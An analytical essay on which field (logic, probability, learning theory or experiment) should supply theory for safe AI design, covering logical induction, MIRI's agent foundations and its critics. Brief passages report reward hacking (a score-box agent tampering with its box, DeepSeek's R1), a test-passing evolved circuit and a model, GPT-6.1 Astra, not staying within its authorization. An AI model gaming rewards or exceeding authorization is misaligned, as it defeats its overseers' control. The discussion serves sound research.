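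The prices are also calibrated, in the sense that among sentences priced near 0.80, the proportion that turn out to be true approaches 80%, provided that it settles at all. It may not settle, and a reasoner can then have a very poor record without having made a mistake. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. The right price for each sentence is 0.50, but the proportion of true sentences so far may be above 90% after a true cluster and below 10% after a false one.

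### Trust in later beliefs

A reasoner who expects to think more carefully tomorrow should usually defer to tomorrow's conclusions. "Logical Induction" proves a version of this for logical inductors. Roughly, an inductor's probability for φ, conditional on φ's price being above 0.95 at some later date, is at least about 0.95, even if φ looks unlikely today.

Because of the Löbian obstacle, a machine that acts only on proofs cannot have this kind of trust. A logical inductor has it without moving to a weaker theory each day, which counts against premise 7 of the argument from understanding, at least for beliefs. The trust has to be approximate because of sentences such as "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 0.80". As n grows, the sentence's price on day n approaches 0.80, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

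Trust in the underlying axioms is more limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns probability close to 1 on day n, for large n, to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols. But its probability that there is no such proof of any length never approaches 1, because the axioms don't imply that claim.

In 2013, Sawin and Demski proved that three reasonable demands on a reasoner's beliefs conflict. No program can even approximate beliefs that satisfy a weak form of coherence, avoid certainty about sentences that have neither a proof nor a disproof, and approach certainty about a general claim as the reasoner checks more and more instances. Many people would want a reasoner to have the last property.

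### How long is the long run?

None of these theorems gives a date by which prices become reliable, because the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. If someone sets every price to 0 for the first billion days and restores the original prices afterwards, the market is still a logical inductor, since a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many bad days.

The algorithm itself gives a bound, but a very loose one. Suppose the trader that sells both φ and ¬φ is hundredth on the list. Its copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹. The combined trader never gains more than $1, and the other copies together never lose more than $2, so this copy can gain at most 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars before weighting. At a gain of 4 cents a day, both prices could be 0.60 on up to about 2 × 10³² days. Any useful trader would probably be much further down a list of all possible programs.

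Each day also requires an enormous amount of computation. To test one set of prices for 30 sentences, the program may have to check more than a billion combinations of true and false, then repeat this for the next set. The team called its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The algorithm also does not choose actions or decide what to think about. A robot at the edge of a road needs a good estimate for one urgent question and should spend no more time on it than the decision requires, but logical induction includes no method for allocating effort this way. Choosing an action raises another problem for a deterministic agent. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if its own program produced an output that it does not in fact produce. This supposition is contradictory, and the team considered it unclear how well logical induction handles such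 cases.

### Predicting a program by reading its code

A recent proposal applies the theory to AI agents that can read each other's source code. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) considers two programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate.

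Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot will find the proof it needs, and both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves that both cooperate, without that assumption. This is the same theorem that stopped a parent machine from trusting its child, but here it lets two unrelated programs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of game in Lean, with an automated system that writes the cooperation proofs.

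FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, even if cooperation is likely. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and that logical induction offers an exact way to update this confidence as proofs arrive. Levine describes the need well, but the two programs may meet only once, and the theory guarantees nothing about a single prediction. An agent might do better to run the other program's code and see what it does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied strategies of this type, in which each program occasionally acts without simulating the other so that the simulations end.

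### Where the reasoning happens

Defenders of the argument from understanding can count logical induction as a success for their method. In a public question-and-answer session that October, MIRI (2016) explained that its researchers had started with a vague problem, turned it into formal requirements, proved some combinations possible and others impossible, and eventually found a way to meet many of the requirements at once. Nate Soares, a co-author of the paper, considered the result serious progress on two, or maybe three, of the five big problems he had named the year before. Logical induction is also a formal theory of reasoning in which new information can lower confidence in a conclusion, which classical logic never allows.

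Logic plays a limited part in logical induction. It supplies the language, the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and the growing list of theorems, but no rule of inference leads from those theorems to a price of 0.10 for a claim about a digit of pi. The price comes from competition among traders, which may use any efficient method, including statistics. The team described the algorithm as similar in spirit to Ray Solomonoff's theory of learning from data, and noted its strong resemblance to common machine learning methods that combine many predictors.

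The same market can also learn about the physical world if we add symbols that the axioms don't mention to represent the results of observations. The limiting prices then give any sequence of results at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives it.

Premise 4 was that logic, with its extensions, is the only formal theory of reasoning we have. That is false unless logical induction counts as an extension of logic, and if it does, the premise is no longer a reason to prefer logic to learning theory. Either way, designing this reasoner required a theory of learning as well as a theory of proof.

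It is less clear that such a theory makes actual AI systems safer. In the same session, Soares reported an important disagreement with Christiano about how hard it would be to align an AI system (roughly, to make it pursue the goals people intend) without a "correct theoretically principled understanding" of its abstract reasoning. In another answer, MIRI played down proof because the main difficulties seemed to lie in design rather than verification. On this view, logical induction is useful if it helps designers work out what good reasoning would be, even if no machine ever runs the algorithm.

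Using the theorems to predict how a trained model such as R1 or Astra will behave would require a proof that the model's design, run indefinitely, meets the criterion. Testing can't show this, because a logical inductor can give any answers at all for a finite number of days. An engineer could still check whether the probabilities a model gives for a conjecture and its negation add up to 1, but the ordinary laws of probability are enough to justify that test.

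## Which field should supply the theory: logic, probability, learning theory or experiment?

Logical induction draws on both logic and learning theory, so its success doesn't settle which field researchers should start with. MIRI started with logic. In its research programme, agent foundations, it looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is and how an agent should reason and decide. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the hoped-for result to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how objects move. Critics have argued since 2013 that MIRI chose the wrong field, and a similar quarrel divided AI researchers in the 1980s.

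### A wet lawn

In the 1980s Peter Cheeseman and Judea Pearl argued that probability should replace logic as the basis of machine reasoning. Many programs of the time reasoned with if-then rules, and Pearl objected that chaining such rules is unsafe. "If the sprinkler ran, the lawn is wet" and "if the lawn is wet, it probably rained" are both sensible, but a program that chains them will conclude that it probably rained because the sprinkler ran.

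Suppose instead that it rains on 20% of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 10% regardless of rain, and that the lawn is wet exactly when at least one of these happened. The lawn is wet on 28% of mornings. Someone who sees a wet lawn should raise the probability that the sprinkler ran from 10% to 10/28, or about 36%. If she then learns that it rained, the probability should go back to 10%, because the rain already explains the wet lawn. From the wet lawn, classical logic allows her to conclude only that it rained or the sprinkler ran, and learning that it rained doesn't change that conclusion.

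Logic handles general facts better than Pearl's networks (Bayes nets) do. "Rain wets every lawn in the street" is one sentence in first-order logic, and it applies even to lawns nobody has listed. A Bayes net has a separate variable for each fact, so every new lawn needs another variable.

Probability theory also depends on logic to determine which statements exclude each other. A reviewer of MIRI's work pointed out that one can assign probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything provable. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, agreed in his *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). One can name one variable φ and another "not φ" and leave them unrelated, since the names are only labels, but the resulting probabilities don't help in reasoning about φ.

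MIRI regarded logic and probability as compatible. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said that Bayes nets fit the outside world better than first-order logic does, but that logic fits transistors. He wanted designers to use logic to prove theorems about the program that does the probabilistic reasoning, not about the world. For example, they might prove that each self-modification can be expected to improve the program's reasoning.

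### Perfect chess and a computer the size of Jupiter

In 2015 MIRI developed Yudkowsky's comparison with perfect chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax because no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move necessarily follows from another. The machine was a hoax, but Claude Shannon answered Poe's argument in 1950 by describing how a computer could play perfectly. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards, marking each earlier position with the best result the player to move can force. No computer could finish this calculation, and it took another 46 years to produce Deep Blue. But MIRI argued that someone who knew only what Poe knew wasn't ready to write a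 practical chess program.

MIRI therefore looked for problems it couldn't solve even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers know in principle how to make such a computer maximize a score that comes out of an indestructible box:

1. Treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box.
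2. Discard the hypotheses that contradict what the computer has observed, and give simpler ones more weight.
3. Choose the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will lead to the highest score.

If the box can be tampered with, the best plan is probably to make it output the highest score forever. Nothing supplies a score for diamond, so the computer would have to search each hypothesis for whatever represents carbon atoms, and still recognize them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI said nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer with no practical limits.

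The breakable box is a point in favour of this method. DeepSeek encountered a milder, related problem in reward hacking, so an idealized analysis can identify a kind of fault that real systems have.

But the argument supports idealized theory in general, not logic in particular. MIRI's favourite precedent was probability theory, which Andrey Kolmogorov gave a firm foundation after centuries of paradoxes. MIRI argued that without it, people could still have built neural networks, but they couldn't have checked whether a system assigned zero probability to a possibility, which would prevent the system from ever learning that the possibility was true.

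Soares gave a practical reason for using logic. Mathematicians already had well-developed tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He said MIRI would switch to better tools if somebody found them, and he expected that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic.

### Searching under the streetlight

In 2013 a defender of MIRI's approach recommended starting with an easier problem, because solving it often provides clues to a harder one. The Löbian obstacle is one such easier problem. Researchers could recognize a solution to it, whereas nobody could say what would count as an answer to "How can an AI keep its purpose through repeated self-modification?" After solving the obstacle, they could ask how much of that original question remains.

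A commenter warned that researchers can get stuck on such precisely stated puzzles. Philosophers had published dozens of papers on one puzzle about probability, and the commenter doubted that more than the first few had helped. Working on several vague questions at once might be better, because an idea that answers all of them is less likely to be wrong.

The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers contain evidence for both sides. Open Philanthropy, a funder, requested them from experts while considering a grant to MIRI. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of a paper's main theorem, and MIRI published clarifications. Errors of this kind are easy to recognize in formal work. But several reviewers doubted that the theorems were worth proving, which no proof can establish.

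One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that logical problems with self-reference were unlikely to affect practical AI systems. The adviser expected systems that reason with probabilities, and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use, to avoid these problems. Soares mostly agreed but, like Christiano, wanted a theory of how people manage to trust themselves. Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics (rules of thumb) rather than proofs. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. This reply works only if the heuristics do approximate such a method, and a trained network's may not.

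A third criticism was that MIRI's theorems described what a reasoner would eventually do, while the reviewer wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now. The reviewer's example of good research was Double Q-learning, a correction to Q-learning, which is a standard method for estimating the value of actions from rewards. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, which is +1 unless all ten are −1. That happens only once in 1,024 cases, so Q-learning nearly always overestimates the value of the best action. Double Q-learning keeps two independent sets of estimates, using one to choose an action and the other to value it, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average.

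Soares agreed that this was valuable research, but thought other people would do it without MIRI. That is a reason for a small institute to study neglected problems, but it doesn't settle whether logic is the best source of theory for the whole field. He thought the main disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about doing without a principled understanding of an AI's reasoning, as in his dispute with Christiano. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first.

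### Dewey's 10%

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated that there was perhaps a 25% chance that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to early advanced AI. Taking into account how few AI researchers supported the theory, he gave a mature version about a 20% chance of significantly helping AI researchers build safe systems if people did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% because he considered another approach more promising.

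Dewey's main evidence was that he knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The best candidate was AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent much like the one that maximizes the box's score. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was much weaker than what MIRI needed. Soares answered that AIXI had mostly combined ideas the field was already using, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. Their theories are strong examples, but none gives a complete account of how an agent should reason, and Dewey doubted that anyone could use such an account.

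Dewey preferred instead to train systems to reason as people do, or in ways people approve of. A harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgement, because even a rough one would include asking before doing anything drastic. Developers could also train it to act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations. He acknowledged that learned rules of reasoning might become unreliable in systems far more capable than people, and that parts of MIRI's work, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might still be necessary.

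Dewey was right that the first advanced systems would be hard to describe in MIRI's terms. But developers have only partly followed the method he hoped for. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers rather than for reasoning steps that people would endorse. R1's success therefore supports his forecast about how people would build AI more than his argument for how to make it safe.

### What learning theory offers

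In 2022 a critic on LessWrong wrote that MIRI had been enthusiastic about logic and causal networks while mostly ignoring learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can perform after seeing a given amount of data. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said MIRI had worked on some problems that were easier to study because other people's work on the harder ones didn't seem to be helping, and those people tended to settle on bad solutions without realizing they were bad. He said MIRI also wanted to train people on problems where even an inexperienced thinker could see that an answer was wrong.

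The critic asked why MIRI hadn't moved on once the exercise had served its purpose. Logic had helped to define several problems, but the critic didn't think it would solve them. Yudkowsky's answer is a reasonable defence of logic as training for researchers, but it gives no reason to expect that the central problems of AI safety are problems of logic. It is also a much weaker claim than MIRI's supporters had made in 2013.

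Another participant asked Yudkowsky about Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing an alternative based on learning theory. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* lists MIRI among her funders, so MIRI evidently came to see some value in such work.

Learning theorists often measure success by regret, which is how much worse a program does than the best of some set of strategies. Suppose a program predicts each day whether it will rain, using 1,000 rules of thumb. A standard method gives each rule a weight, follows one chosen at random in proportion to the weights, and reduces the weights of rules that were wrong. With N rules and T days, the expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule is at most:

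√(T × ln N / 2)

Over 10,000 days this is about 186 extra mistakes, or less than 2% of the predictions. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about the weather. Unlike the theorems about logical induction, it also gives a figure for a specific day. But the best of the 1,000 rules may itself predict poorly, and the bound limits only the number of extra mistakes, so any one of them could still be fatal.

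Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesianism, addresses a different weakness. Many guarantees for probabilistic learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes the world. That is unrealistic for a machine that is part of the world and much smaller than it. In Kosoy's theory a hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it may state only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result. At even odds, a $1 bet on heads could lose 20 cents on average, and a $1 bet on tails could lose 40 cents, so the agent declines both. Like the cautious model of the water tank, this approach can rule out useful actions.

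Existing bounds are much less useful for systems like R1. A formula closely related to the one above limits how far a model's error rate on new questions can exceed its error rate on the training questions, if both sets of questions are drawn at random from the same source. The limit is roughly √(ln N / 2m), where N is the number of possible models and m is the number of training questions. R1-Zero trained on at most 332,800 questions. Even if each of its 671 billion parameters has only 256 possible values, the limit is more than 2,000, but no error rate can exceed 1. Researchers have sharper methods than counting every possible network, but they don't yet have a good theory of why training works as well as it does. Kosoy has said such a theory will more likely than not exist within a decade.

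### Is agent foundations like computer science or like string theory?

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends research that tries to understand something in the real world by proving theorems, which makes it neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Altair, who works in the field, finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help him. Powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to test, and he doesn't think current models display what he wants to understand. He believes people already have enough information about agents and now need to understand it. He argues that Alan Turing likewise worked out the theory of computation without running experiments, and that people invented general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers.

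Two commenters on Altair's essay pointed out that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that its use in building computers came later. This weakens the essay's claim that Turing was trying to help people build better computers, but the example still shows that a theory can prove useful even when its inventor wasn't trying to help build a machine.

The longest criticism came from an anonymous commenter who thought such examples were selective, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The commenter added that computation may be unusually easy to define exactly. Another commenter replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that Galileo's ideas about motion and Claude Shannon's information theory owed much to abstract thought. The critic answered that theories about nature succeeded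 only after experiments had exposed the flaws in their early versions.

The critic also pointed out that people and current AI models are available for study. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, there seems little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. This is a strong objection to the claim that researchers have all the information they need, because they don't know how closely real systems resemble the agents in their theorems. Altair replied that he constantly checks his assumptions against what he knows of the world and intends to apply his theory. But after a little over three years, he didn't have a theory that made strong enough claims to test.

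Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also out of reach of experiments. Altair answered that he wanted a theory of agents in general, including current ones, and that it should make testable predictions. When Showell asked for examples, Cole Wyeth offered his own earlier prediction that language models would imitate Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without further training. That predictor considers all the programs that could have produced a sequence and gives shorter ones more weight. Wyeth said that a test had apparently borne out his prediction. He called the evidence loose, but the example shows that an idealized theory, in this case a theory of learning, can lead to an experiment on existing models.

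In a 2026 series of posts, *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 rejects the compromise that the field is worthwhile but needs more contact with experiments. Fernand0 argues that if future textbooks contain a self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agents, the field doesn't need experiments, and if they don't, there is no such field. But a self-contained theory can still be false of what people want to apply it to. Euclid's geometry is a complete body of proofs, yet physicists needed measurements to find out that it doesn't describe space exactly.

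*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complains that no progress in agent foundations makes the field's goal seem closer, and that nobody has shown the goal to be impossible. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* criticizes researchers for sometimes building "a castle in the sky" on unstated assumptions, and proposes basing each theory on explicit axioms. So even a critic of excessive abstraction may want researchers to use more logic, at least to make their assumptions clear.

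### Comparing the fields

A theory for designers of safe AI should apply to the systems people build, make testable predictions, and cover a system's reasoning about itself, but no field does well on all three.

| | Systems as built | Checkable predictions | Reasoning about oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Chips, proof checkers and simple safety switches, but not the reasoning of trained networks | Exact, if the axioms are true | Precise limits, and a few partial solutions |
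| Probability | Part of every language model's training and output | Error rates and calibration, if the assumptions hold | Ordinary probability assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence |
| Learning theory | Good bounds for simple learners, very loose ones for large networks | Number of mistakes within a given time | Some theories of learners that are part of the world they learn about |
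| Experiment | Anything that exists | Reliable for situations like those tested | Can measure self-knowledge, but doesn't explain it |
| Informal study | Anything people can observe or discuss | Often too vague to fail | Many insights, few definite results |

Informal study belongs in the table. Kaarel, another commenter on Altair's essay, doubted that there will ever be one theory of agents. Kaarel sees the study of thinking as an already rich field that includes Darwin on evolution, Wittgenstein on language and Gödel on logic, and that will keep growing new branches. Harman's distinction between implication and belief revision, which he drew without a formal system, is an example of what informal study can achieve.

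Experiment has the clearest advantage for systems that already exist, but its results can depend on conditions nobody thought to vary. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. MIRI recounts that one design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test but would have failed in a room without the computer. Testing it on a simulated board would not have revealed the problem unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

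In the conversation MIRI published, Yudkowsky gave a similar example about goals. An AI might make people happy 10,000 times because that is the only way it can get them to smile. If it later finds a way to produce smiles directly, its earlier record no longer predicts what it will do. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, replied that a system with such a crude goal would probably fail in more ordinary ways first. Their reply is plausible for crude systems, but GPT-6.1 Astra was capable enough that OpenAI had already scheduled its release when tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within its authorization.

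Logic has its strongest claim in the last column. Gödel and Löb found exact limits on what a system can prove about itself, and Soares pointed out that the method of self-reference isn't specific to systems based on logic. The kind of program that defeats any attempt to calculate coherent probabilities would also defeat a trained network's forecasts, if the program could see each forecast before acting. Researchers who start from learning theory therefore still have to deal with self-reference, but they don't have to start with it. For most of the mistakes that AI systems make today, data and experiments are a better starting point.
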